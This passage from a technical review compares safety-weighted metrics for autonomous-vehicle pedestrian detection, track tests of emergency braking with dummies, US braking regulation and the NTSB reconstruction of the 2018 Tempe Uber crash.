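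The steering measure includes sideways movement but assumes that it continues unchanged. A child standing 3 metres to the side of the car's centre line would get a steering demand of zero because the car would miss her if she stayed still, but that value would be wrong if she ran into the car's path.

### Weights from distance and direction

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give every object a criticality weight from 0 to 1. They calculate how far away it is now, how close it will come to the car if both keep their present velocity, and how long that will take. Each of these three values produces a score:

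score = 1 − (value ÷ limit)²

A value beyond its limit scores 0. The weight combines the distance score D, the closest-approach score C and the time score T:

weight = 1 − (1 − D) × (1 − C) × (1 − T)

One high score is enough to produce a high weight, so the choice of limits matters a lot. The table applies two of the paper's settings to people standing 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The limits are listed in the order present distance, closest approach and time.

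| Position of the person | Weight with limits of 20 m, 20 m and 8 s | Weight with limits of 25 m, 5 m and 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| In the car's path | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 m to the side, at the kerb | 0.99 | 0 |
| 10 m to the side, behind a fence | 0.98 | 0 |

With the wider limits, the metric barely distinguishes the person behind the fence from the one in the road, which is the fault in AP it was meant to correct. With the narrower limits, it ignores the person at the kerb. Neither setting gives her an intermediate weight, although she is the one a careful driver would watch. Ceccarelli and Montecchi say the limits should be chosen to suit the application.

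The metric replaces ordinary recall with safety-weighted recall, which is the total weight of the detected objects, calculated from the detector's own estimates, divided by the total true weight of all labelled objects. An error in the estimates can therefore hide a miss. Suppose two pedestrians each have a true weight of 0.5. The detector misses one and gives the other a weight of 1 because it overestimates her speed. Safety-weighted recall is then 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5), or 100%. The matching version of precision falls to 50%, so the error still lowers the combined score, critical average precision.

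The paper compared nine detectors on nuScenes under 1,500 combinations of limits, again for cars only. When a detection had to be within 0.5 metres of the labelled centre, critical average precision ranked the detectors differently from AP in 567 of the combinations. When the allowed distance was 4 metres, the rankings differed in 1,425.

The disagreement was smaller than it looks from these numbers. In one example with the 4-metre limit, the detector with the highest AP scored 88.9% and the next 88.6%. The weighted metric put the second detector first, at 92.9%, and the former leader third, at 92.6%. At the 0.5-metre limit, the two camera detectors scored well below the seven lidar detectors under both metrics. For cars, weighting by danger mostly reordered detectors that were already almost tied. The result might differ for pedestrians, whose detection falls more steeply with distance.

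### The severity of a collision

None of these weights depends on whether the missed object is a person or a lorry. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025), first presented at a conference in 2020, accounts for the injuries that a collision would probably cause.

For detection alone, their safety score starts from the average of two ordinary measures. The first is 1 minus the ratio of misses and false alarms to labelled objects. The second is the average overlap between detected and labelled boxes, with stricter requirements for objects close to the car. A system that also tracks objects gets a second score of this kind, with full marks for position errors below 0.8 metres and none for errors above 2.5 metres.

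The metric then looks for missed objects that the car might hit. It projects everybody's movement forward for 1.1 times the car's braking time and compares the gaps with the safe distances in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving. If a missed object comes too close, the metric estimates the impact speed and multiplies the score by a severity factor:

| Likely result of the collision | Factor |
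|---|---|
| Almost no effect | 0.9 |
| Minor injuries | 0.75 |
| Serious injuries | 0.5 |
| Death | 0 |

The worst case in each frame determines the factor. Late detection lowers the score further, but a delay of up to 0.1 seconds after an object enters the safety zone has no effect. A delay as long as the car's braking time reduces the score to zero.

In an example from KITTI, the detector found five of nine objects and raised no false alarms, so its recall was 56% and its precision 100%. One of the missed objects was a cyclist whom the car would probably have killed, so the safety score was 0. Volk and colleagues had raised the speeds in the scene to create a collision, so the example shows how the metric works but is not a real near miss. A detector that missed only the cyclist would get the same score for that frame as one that missed everything.

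They also tested three image detectors, all old by now, on KITTI and in simulated scenes:

| Detector | mAP on KITTI (%) | Safety score on KITTI | Recall on a simulated country road (%) | Safety score on the country road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 51 | 0.48 | 60 | 0.78 |
| Faster R-CNN | 64 | 0.46 | 36 | 0.52 |
| RRC | 69 | 0.69 | 14 | 0.79 |

Faster R-CNN had a much higher mAP on KITTI than YOLOv3 but a slightly lower safety score, which suggests that it missed or misplaced more of the objects that mattered for safety. On the country road, RRC had the lowest recall but the highest safety score, which is "very good" on the paper's scale. The scene contained only two other road users, and the detectors rarely found the distant one, which posed no danger.

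This result doesn't quite follow from the printed formula. A detector with a recall of 14% could score at most 0.57 even with perfect boxes, so the calculation presumably left out the distant object. That may be reasonable, but someone who saw only "0.79, very good" would not know that the detector had missed most of what was labelled. Volk and colleagues add that a high score doesn't guarantee a safe vehicle, because forecasting and planning matter just as much.

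*EPSM* (2025), a later metric from the same group, drops tracking and scores each object by criticality and severity. It surrounds a pedestrian with a circular danger zone whose radius is the distance she would cover in 4 seconds at her current speed, which is 5.2 metres if she is walking at 1.3 metres per second. A person standing still at the kerb therefore has a zone of zero size.

### A metric for pedestrian movement

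*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by assuming that every pedestrian might walk at 2.8 metres per second, whatever their current speed. Its metric, CVRU, uses the area a pedestrian could reach within the forecast period, which is roughly a circle, shifted slightly forwards because turning round takes time. If this area overlaps the area the car could reach, the pedestrian counts as critical. Anyone on the road ahead within twice the car's braking distance, or within 6 metres if that is greater, also counts as critical.

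The researchers tested CVRU on 480 scenarios from DeepAccident, a set of simulated crashes. Each scenario was recorded from four vehicles, giving a total of 161,744 frames with 5.5 million labelled objects. The table shows how well several metrics identified the pedestrians marked critical in the researchers' labels. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Time to accident, a later metric related to TTC, is the time between the start of an evasive manoeuvre and the collision.

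| Metric | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 99 | 3 | 0.06 |
| Time to accident | 9 | 97 | 0.16 |
| RSS | 61 | 28 | 0.39 |
| CVRU | 96 | 45 | 0.57 |

(CVRU's own precision and recall would give an F1 of 0.61.)

Recall here means the share of critical pedestrians that the metric recognised when given perfect information about their positions, not the recall of a detector. CVRU did much better than the older metrics, but it still classed 55% of the critical pedestrians as uncritical. An evaluator who used it to select pedestrians for a safety test would therefore leave out more than half of the critical ones.

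Time to accident flags almost everyone as critical, so its precision of 9% suggests that about 9% of the pedestrians were critical. A rule that called every pedestrian critical would then also have an F1 of about 0.16. TTC has a lower F1 than that rule but nearly perfect precision, so F1 alone is a poor measure of it.

The comparison also depends on which of the researchers' two kinds of label defines "critical". The first marks an object as critical only if TTC, RSS and a third metric all flag it. If the results used that label alone, TTC's recall would be 100%, because TTC would have flagged every critical pedestrian. The results must therefore rest largely on the second kind, which marks a pedestrian as critical if they could reach the car's future path by walking in any direction at their present speed.

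This second rule is much like CVRU, since both check whether the area a pedestrian could reach overlaps the area the car could reach. TTC checks whether the pedestrian will be hit if neither she nor the car changes course. A woman walking along the pavement can be critical under this rule but not under TTC, so TTC's recall of 3% partly reflects a different definition of danger. The labelling rule also has the weakness of *EPSM*, because it gives a standing pedestrian a circle of zero radius and marks her as uncritical unless the car is going to drive over the spot where she stands.

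In the same paper, the researchers trained statistical models to predict the labels for all road users, and the best reached an F1 of 0.94. The inputs included each object's class, position and relative velocity, from which the labelling rules can largely be worked out, so the result mainly shows that a model can learn to reproduce the rules. They also chose each model's decision threshold on the test data, which makes the scores somewhat too high.

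As *CarlaNCAP* noted, DeepAccident's collisions never involve vulnerable road users, so the data can't show whether the pedestrians CVRU flags are the ones most likely to be hit.

### The effect on a planner

A metric can use a planner, instead of hand-written rules about distance and speed, to weigh a missed person by danger. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network as the planner on 1.2 million car paths from nuScenes. Its input is an overhead map with the boxes of all objects from the past 2 seconds. For each quarter of a second over the next 4 seconds, it gives the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre square of a grid.

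Planning KL-divergence (PKL) measures how far apart the planner's probabilities are when it runs on the true boxes and when it runs on the detector's boxes. For each grid square at each time step, the evaluator multiplies the probability from the true boxes by the logarithm of that probability divided by the one from the detector's boxes. The sum over all squares and time steps is 0 for a perfect detector and rises as the plans diverge.

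Suppose the car can end up in only two positions. Given the true boxes, the planner assigns a 90% chance that the car will have stopped before a crossing and a 10% chance that it will have driven on. If the detector misses the pedestrian on the crossing and the probabilities reverse, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 1.76. If it misses someone behind a fence and the probabilities shift only to 88% and 12%, the divergence is 0.002, so the metric gives this miss far less weight without needing a specific rule about fences.

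When Philion and colleagues removed vehicles from the ground-truth boxes, PKL rose more for near and fast ones, while the nuScenes detection score (NDS) hardly changed. They then showed people 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS ranked two sets of errors in opposite order, and asked which set was more dangerous. The answer matched PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses. Some comments suggested that the participants, recruited online, hadn't fully understood the task. The study also measured opinions about danger, not what would have happened.

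PKL depends on what the planner has learned, and this planner has little information about people. Its input shows where boxes are but not what they contain, so a pedestrian is just a rectangle of about five grid cells. The planner learned from drivers in ordinary traffic, which includes almost no emergencies. If those drivers rarely slowed for people waiting at the kerb, missing such a person would hardly affect PKL.

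In one of the scenes where a detector did best on PKL, it reported several pedestrians who weren't there, but these errors made no difference because the car was waiting at a light. Philion and colleagues acknowledge that a robotaxi, for example, needs to detect people on the pavement accurately, and they don't recommend using PKL alone.

Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, calculated PKL for every entry in the nuScenes detection contest. PKL and mAP ranked the entries similarly overall, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 means identical order), but the correlation was only 0.47 among entries with an mAP above 45%. PKL therefore adds little when one detector is clearly better than another, though it can change the choice between good detectors.

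The night results show a serious problem with averaging PKL over scenes. For a lidar detector called Noah, mAP fell from 65% on all scenes to 39% at night, but median PKL improved from 0.65 to 0.25. MonoDIS also improved, from 1.79 to 1.22, although its mAP at night was only 8%. Guo and colleagues suggest that night scenes are easier to plan for because they contain fewer objects, especially pedestrians. A detector can make few harmful mistakes on an empty road, so the typical night frame gets a good score. But the median doesn't show how a detector performs in the few frames where somebody is on the road, and most US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

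PKL also rises far more for some false alarms than for a failure to detect anything. A detector that reported nothing had a mean PKL of about 55, while placing five false cars in a circle 3 metres from the vehicle raised PKL to 199. This ranking makes sense for measuring how much the plan changes, since a surrounded car has to stop and one that detects nothing can usually follow its lane. But it seems to be the reverse of how dangerous the two errors are to pedestrians.

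PKL also depends on the detector's confidence threshold. Noah's PKL was 0.64 with a threshold of 0.5 for cars and 2.02 with no threshold. A PKL comparison between detectors therefore holds only for the thresholds used.

*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner to choose which parts of the camera image to examine closely before the detector has found anything. The method inserts imaginary objects into the scene and records where one would make the car brake harder. The software then examines only those places, and the objects already affecting the car's action, at high resolution. On three driving datasets, this used about a quarter of the pixels and led to the same action as examining the whole image at high resolution in about 98% of frames. That figure measures agreement with the high-resolution detector's action, not with the correct one, so it would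 also count a frame in which both versions miss a pedestrian and drive on.

### Testing the metrics against driving

A danger-weighted metric is useful only if it predicts harm better than average precision does. In *Object criticality for safer navigation*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) found that papers proposing such metrics rarely show this. They then tested whether criticality weights could improve a plan, as measured by planning KL-divergence (PKL) on ten nuScenes sequences.

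Discarding detections with low criticality helped, lowering one lidar detector's median PKL from 22.7 to 9.0. Keeping every detection that might be dangerous, even at low confidence, had more obvious safety value, but it made PKL slightly worse, at 27.3, because it also kept many false detections. In one scene, though, it restored a bus that the detector would otherwise have discarded, and the planned path moved closer to the correct one. Ceccarelli and Montecchi conclude that PKL can't measure safety, because even a small change in a path can be dangerous.

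*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* is a more direct test. Schreier, Renz and colleagues put 16 lidar detectors into the same simulated car, let each drive 36 city routes of about 1.5 kilometres, and counted the collisions. They then calculated how closely each metric tracked the number of collisions, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship:

| Metric | Correlation with collisions |
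|---|---|
| AP weighted by closeness to the car | 0.955 |
| NDS | 0.907 |
| AP | 0.903 |
| Average difference between planned paths | 0.770 |
| Difference between the paths' end points | 0.653 |

The simplest danger weighting, which divides each object's weight by its distance from the car, did best. It needs no assumption about how anybody will move. The two planner-based measures did worse than plain AP. They are simpler than PKL but, like PKL, they compare the plans made from true objects with those made from detected objects.

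With only 16 detectors, the advantage of closeness weighting over AP is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for AP's correlation runs from about 0.74 to 0.97, which includes the weighted version's correlation. Eight of the detectors were half-trained copies of the other eight. This widens the range of quality and probably raises all the correlations, since almost any metric ranks a good detector above a poor one. The study used a single planner, and its authors warn that another might react to different errors. It also counted all collisions together, so it doesn't show which metric best predicts collisions with pedestrians.

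Weighting by closeness lowered the correlation with the simulator's overall driving score, which also rewards finishing the route. Schreier and colleagues explain that this weighting favours detectors that make the car drive defensively and complete less of the route.

Tests of planners give another reason for caution about comparing paths. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared planners' scores on recorded data with their driving scores in a simulator. The average distance between the planned and the recorded path had no significant correlation with the driving score, while a newer composite score from the NAVSIM benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.90 with it across eight planners. A score from recorded data can therefore predict simulated driving well, but each score has to be tested.

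Nobody appears to have tested whether a better danger-weighted score means fewer injuries on real roads. A company could test this by running two detectors with different scores in otherwise identical cars. The cars would have to drive a very long way, because collisions with pedestrians are rare and the difference between two good detectors would probably be small.

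## Track tests of complete cars with pedestrian and cyclist dummies

On a closed track, engineers can drive a real car at a dummy and check whether it brakes, whereas danger-weighted metrics estimate how hard a car would have to brake after a missed detection. The track test covers the whole system, from the sensors to the brakes. Most published results are for driver assistance in consumer cars, not driverless vehicles.

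### How a track test works

*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring club AAA, describes a typical set-up. A motorised platform carries an adult-sized dummy across the road at right angles while a car approaches at 40 km/h. Instruments record the car's position and its distance from the dummy 100 times a second. A microphone picks up the car's collision warning, and a sensor on the brake pedal confirms that the test driver did not brake.

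The engineers time the dummy so that a chosen point on the car's front would hit it if the car didn't brake. Suppose that point is a quarter of the way across a car 1.8 metres wide, and the dummy walks at 5 km/h. The dummy is then in the car's path for only a third of a second before the impact. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 8.8 metres to stop from 40 km/h, so it has to start braking when the dummy is still about 65 centimetres outside its path. The car must therefore detect the dummy and predict that it will keep walking.

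Testers usually report the share of runs in which the car avoided the dummy, the reduction in speed before impact, or both. The choice matters because a car that slows from 40 to 10 km/h before hitting the dummy fails on the first measure, even though a real pedestrian would be much better off than if the car had not braked.

A failed run doesn't show which part of the system failed. If the car never slows, the detector may have missed the dummy or detected it with a confidence below the braking threshold. Successful runs are also limited evidence, because engineers can repeat each test only a few times. Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

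### What carries over to driverless cars

The percentages from these tests don't apply to robotaxis. The tested cars usually rely on cameras and radar, while robotaxis commonly have lidar. Automatic emergency braking also activates only when a collision is imminent, whereas a driverless car can slow down as soon as it detects somebody walking towards the road.

The method carries over better to driverless cars, but the car should set its own approach speed rather than have the tester fix it at 40 km/h. If it approached a dark crossing at 25 km/h, a fair test would give it credit for the lower speed.

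### Euro NCAP and IIHS

Euro NCAP tests emergency braking with both pedestrian and cyclist dummies. Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues describe several of its pedestrian scenarios in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*. In these scenarios, an adult walks out from the near side of the road, an adult crosses from the far side, or a child steps out from behind parked vehicles. The team came from a Swedish test track, Toyota, Volvo Cars, a traffic-measurement company and two insurers, and it advised Euro NCAP on its 2026 protocol.

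Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol adds "robustness layers", which make a standard scenario more like a real street. One layer, called clutter, places street furniture or other people near the dummy without completely hiding it. For now, Euro NCAP applies only one layer at a time to its 2023 scenarios. It could add more in its next update, due in 2029, and China's rating programme plans a similar change in 2027.

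The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, also rates cars on whether they brake for child and adult pedestrian dummies. It introduced a night test after finding that the systems worked poorly in the dark. The first results, *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, listed only four 2022 models as "superior". The cars that received no credit barely slowed, or didn't slow at all, in several scenarios with either low or high beams. IIHS gave separate ratings for day and night until 2024, and its current ratings emphasise performance at night.

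### The American emergency-braking rule

US law will eventually require pedestrian AEB on all new cars and light trucks, but the deadline is uncertain. In May 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which covers vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, summarise its main requirements:

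| Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Avoid a collision at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h) |
| Imminent collision with a vehicle | Brake automatically at speeds up to 90 mph (145 km/h) |
| Pedestrian ahead | Detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically at speeds up to 45 mph (72 km/h) |

The 72 km/h figure is the highest speed at which the brakes must engage, which is less demanding than stopping in time from that speed. The standard also includes tests in which the car must avoid hitting the pedestrian dummy. In one of these tests, the dummy is hidden at first. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in the set-up of that test. The requirements cover vehicles and pedestrians but not cyclists.

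Large carmakers have until September 1, 2029 to comply, and small ones have an extra year. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving both deadlines back by two years. The agency is still asking for public comments, so the 2029 deadline stands for now, even though the title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests a final decision. A lawsuit by the carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, has been on hold since February 2025.

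NHTSA's main reason for the delay is that, in its preliminary tests, 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Critics think carmakers have had enough time. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group finds the delay especially odd because the government is speeding up the introduction of automated vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking. In 2024, NHTSA estimated that the rule would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year.

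NHTSA (2025) also postponed adding pedestrian AEB to the government's consumer ratings by one model year, from 2026 to 2027.

### Reflective clothing at night

A car that does well in a standard night test can still fail when the dummy wears different clothing. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester for IIHS. Each car approached at 40 km/h while an adult dummy crossed from the near or far side of the road.

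The dummy wore one of four outfits: all black, all white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The placement of the strips helps human drivers recognise a walking person by their movement. Kidd and Spivey also tested the crossing with no street lighting, with 10 lux and with 20 lux, the level the US government recommends. They tested every combination of outfit and street lighting with low beams, and also tested the all-black outfit with high beams and no street lighting.

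The table shows the average percentage by which the Honda and the Mazda slowed before impact, as published in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A full stop counts as 100%.

| Outfit | Honda, no street lighting | Honda, 10 lux | Honda, 20 lux | Mazda, no street lighting | Mazda, 10 lux | Mazda, 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 9 | 39 | 30 | 31 | 84 |
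| White | 0 | 95 | 62 | 38 | 33 | 32 |
| Reflective jacket | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53 | 58 | 62 |
| Reflective strips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black, with high beams | 40 | – | – | 68 | – | – |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 runs and the Mazda in 88% of its 59. Neither car slowed for the reflective strips under any lighting. The Honda also never slowed for the reflective jacket, although it slowed by an average of 39% for the same dummy in black under 20 lux of street lighting. For the Mazda, the jacket helped on darker roads but not at 20 lux.

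The Forester stopped in time in 52 of its 53 runs. IIHS reports that it slowed by more than 80% in the other run, when the dummy wore reflective strips under 10 lux. But the car's average speed reduction over all 53 runs was 98%, which is possible only if it slowed by about 20% or less in that run. The 80% figure is probably the average for that combination of clothing and light.

Each number in the table averages only four or five runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. For example, the Honda's better result for white clothing at 10 lux than at 20 isn't good evidence that less light helps. Neither car responded to the strips at any of the three light levels, which is much harder to explain by chance.

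Nobody knows why the strips had this effect. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered separate bright segments instead of a whole person. They also warn that standard dummies may encourage companies to tailor their systems too narrowly to the test, which would resemble the pedestrian detectors described earlier that did well on a familiar benchmark and worse elsewhere. Before this experiment, IIHS had given the CR-V its second-highest night rating, "advanced", in tests where the dummies wore black shirts and blue trousers. The Forester had the highest rating, so the standard test ranked the two cars in the right order.

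### Road workers' clothing

The IIHS result may not apply to road workers, whose reflective strips are usually sewn onto bright orange or yellow fabric rather than black. AAA tested this using high-visibility work clothing, a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material. The cars were a 2024 Honda Accord and 2025 versions of the Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3.

By day, the work clothing did no harm and sometimes helped. At night, its effect depended on the car, ranging from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. The problem is therefore not limited to strips on black fabric.

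AAA had tested earlier versions of the same four models in 2019, when none of them avoided the dummy at night. In 2025, the newer versions avoided a dummy in ordinary clothing in 60% of night runs. That figure is an average over four models that behaved very differently, so it doesn't predict how another car will do, and all the runs used one adult dummy at one speed. Recent public tests provide much less evidence about children, cyclists and e-scooter riders at night.

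### How the tests compare with real crashes

To find out what standard tests leave out, Petersson and colleagues compared them with German and Swedish crash records. They concentrated on crashes in which the car drove straight ahead and the pedestrian crossed its path, because this situation is the most common and causes the most injuries. It accounts for about half of all pedestrian crashes and about two thirds of the deaths:

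| Type of crash | Germany, all (%) | Germany, fatal (%) | Sweden, all (%) | Sweden, fatal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight crossing | 52 | 63 | 53 | 68 |
| Car turning | 16 | 6 | 12 | 5 |
| Car reversing | 17 | 3 | 16 | 8 |
| Walking along the road | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Other or unknown | 12 | 25 | 12 | 12 |

(The German figures are weighted to represent all crashes reported to the police, and the Swedish ones come from insurance claims.)

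Tests in which a dummy crosses straight ahead of the car therefore use the right basic situation. A speed of 40 km/h is also realistic. Two seconds before impact, cars in 471 reconstructed German crashes averaged 37 km/h when the pedestrian came from the right and 44 km/h when the pedestrian came from the left. The standard deviation was about 15 km/h, so many cars were going much faster.

Real pedestrians move less regularly than dummies. At a crossing in Stockholm, sensors recorded people slowing down as they approached the road and speeding up just before stepping into it. At another crossing, in Norway, many people cut the corner and entered the road at an angle. A forecast that assumes pedestrians walk at a steady speed and at right angles to the road would be more accurate for the test dummy than for these people.

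The surroundings differ even more. Petersson and colleagues examined 140 straight-crossing crashes using site photographs, police reports, reconstructions and, for 33 of them, images from the car's camera. In 124 cases, they found posts, fences, bins or other clutter on the side the pedestrian came from. Most scenes had several posts. In 67 cases, something, most often a stopped or moving vehicle, had partly or completely hidden the pedestrian just before the crash. Existing tests include a child behind parked vehicles on the near side, but not a person who appears between vehicles on the far side.

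These counts show that pedestrian crashes seldom happen in surroundings as empty as a test track. They don't show that posts contribute to crashes, because posts are common on city streets and the study has no comparison group of streets where the car stopped in time. The team also didn't choose the 140 cases at random.

The paper proposes adding one object at a time to the existing tests. In one test, an adult dummy walks out from the near side behind a row of four bollards. In another, it crosses from the far side past a traffic island with a signpost 7 centimetres thick that carries two signs. Both obstacles break up the dummy's outline without hiding it for long. If a car stops for the dummy without the signpost but hits the dummy when the signpost is in place, engineers know that adding the signpost caused the failure. Testing every combination of objects, light and weather on a track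 would take far too long. Simulation could cover more combinations, but only with sensor models realistic enough to reproduce such perception failures, which are still in development.

### False activations

More realistic tests could also reward cars that brake too readily. Petersson and colleagues caution that evaluators have to weigh correct braking against false activations and consider what the driver intends to do. This is difficult in the example at the start of this section, where the car can avoid the dummy only if it starts braking before the dummy enters its path. A real pedestrian in the same position may be about to stop at the kerb, which would make hard braking a false alarm.

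A test in which the dummy always walks into the road cannot show whether a car brakes unnecessarily. Evaluators could add runs in which the dummy stops at the kerb and the car should keep going. In its 2026 proposal, NHTSA asks the public for data on false braking and its dangers. The carmakers' association has argued that the rule as written would frustrate drivers.

### People who are not upright

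Standard pedestrian dummies stand or walk, but a person lying in the road has a low, wide outline that is easily confused with debris or a shadow. In Japan, people lying on the road made up 0.6% of pedestrian casualties from 2012 to 2016 but 8.3% of pedestrian deaths. More than 80% of these collisions happened at night.

Under a July 2026 proposal, researchers would report results separately for people who are lying, sitting, kneeling, crouching or falling. The proposal is a checklist for research papers, not an official test, and it sets no pass mark. Its most useful suggestion is to count a person as missed if the system hasn't detected them by the last moment at which the car could still stop. At 50 km/h, with half a second of delay and firm braking, the car needs about 21 metres to stop. A person first detected at 15 metres would therefore count as missed, even if the system detected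 them in every later frame.

### The effect on actual pedestrian crashes

Pedestrian AEB prevents some crashes on public roads. A 2022 study by Cicchino, cited by Kidd and Spivey, found that cars with the system had 27% fewer police-reported pedestrian crashes, but it found no benefit at night on unlit roads. According to Petersson and colleagues, research based on crash records in several countries has generally found only a limited effect on crashes with pedestrians and cyclists.

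About three quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, so a system that worked only in daylight could prevent at most about a quarter of them. Some of the deaths after dark happen on lit roads, where AEB may help more than on unlit ones.

A 27% reduction is also far below what cars achieve in good daylight tests, probably partly because about half of real pedestrian crashes are not straight crossings. When a car turns or reverses, a system designed for somebody crossing straight ahead may not react in time, or at all. Some systems also work poorly at higher speeds, according to IIHS's *Designers must make vehicles safe for everyone, not just drivers and passengers*.

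The 2022 study necessarily covers older cars, and AAA's results suggest that newer ones brake more reliably at night. If they do, crash records should eventually show a benefit after dark too. Researchers will need several years of data from the newer cars to confirm this, and will have to account for differences in who drives cars with and without the newer systems, and where and when they drive them.

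## Crash investigations involving pedestrians and cyclists

Crash investigators can often find out which part of an automated car failed, because the car records its sensor output, how its software classified each object and the action it chose. A collision with a dummy on a test track rarely shows this. The car may have failed to detect a person, misclassified them or predicted the wrong path, or it may have made none of these errors but responded badly.

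Two crashes with pedestrians, in Tempe, Arizona, and in San Francisco, have public reconstructions detailed enough to separate these stages.

### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h) on a dry road with street lighting. One operator sat at the wheel to supervise it.

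The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, obtained the car's data. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was in the right lane.

| Seconds before impact | Class given to the woman | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
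| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

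The radar detected her when the car was almost 110 metres away, and the system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

The software failed to predict the woman's path correctly because it kept changing her classification. Whenever it gave an object a new class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path and relied on an assumed goal. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", so it treated the object as stationary. The woman's earlier positions would have shown that she was moving sideways across the road, but the software discarded them each time it reclassified her. At an ordinary walking speed of 1.3 metres per second, she would have covered more than 3 metres, roughly the width of a lane, in the last 2.5 seconds.

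The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still use someone's measured velocity to predict that they would cross elsewhere, but only if it detected them continually and kept classifying them as a pedestrian, so labelling the woman correctly once or twice would not have been enough to predict that she would cross.

The car was about 22 metres from the woman, 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software finally forecast that she would be in its path. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. During the pause, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, without alerting the operator. It then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because Uber had designed it to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. The car hit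 her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The pause probably mattered less than the limits Uber had set on braking. The system could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would still have hit her at about 56 km/h with these limits but no pause. With the hardest braking the police thought possible on that road, and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the impact speed would have been about 30 km/h. To stop in time within its limits, the car would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. At that moment the software still predicted that a bicycle would continue along the left lane.

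The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than a software error, as the probable cause. Her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. They also criticised Uber's weak safety culture and its decision to switch off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them.

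Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to brake hard even when it can't avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. This is weak evidence of a general improvement, because engineers who fix software after studying a crash will probably make sure it passes a replay of that crash.

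### How benchmarks would have scored the Tempe errors

A metric that ignored class would have scored this system highly, because it detected the woman early and kept detecting her. Most benchmarks, though, score each class separately. A "vehicle" report at her position would count as a missed pedestrian and a false vehicle, so AP would reflect the wrong class but would not distinguish it from failing to detect her at all. The "bicycle" reports would score better under rules like MicroVision's, which give a person pushing a bicycle two boxes, because the bicycle would count as found and only the pedestrian as missed.

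AP would barely reflect the repeated changes of class. It scores each frame separately, so a detector that wrongly reports "vehicle" ten times in a row loses about as much as one that alternates between two wrong classes, even though the alternation erased her tracking history. The nuScenes velocity error would not reveal the problem either, because it covers only detections of the correct class. Planning KL-divergence probably wouldn't reveal it, because the planner it uses receives boxes without classes, and the boxes here seem to have been in roughly the right place.

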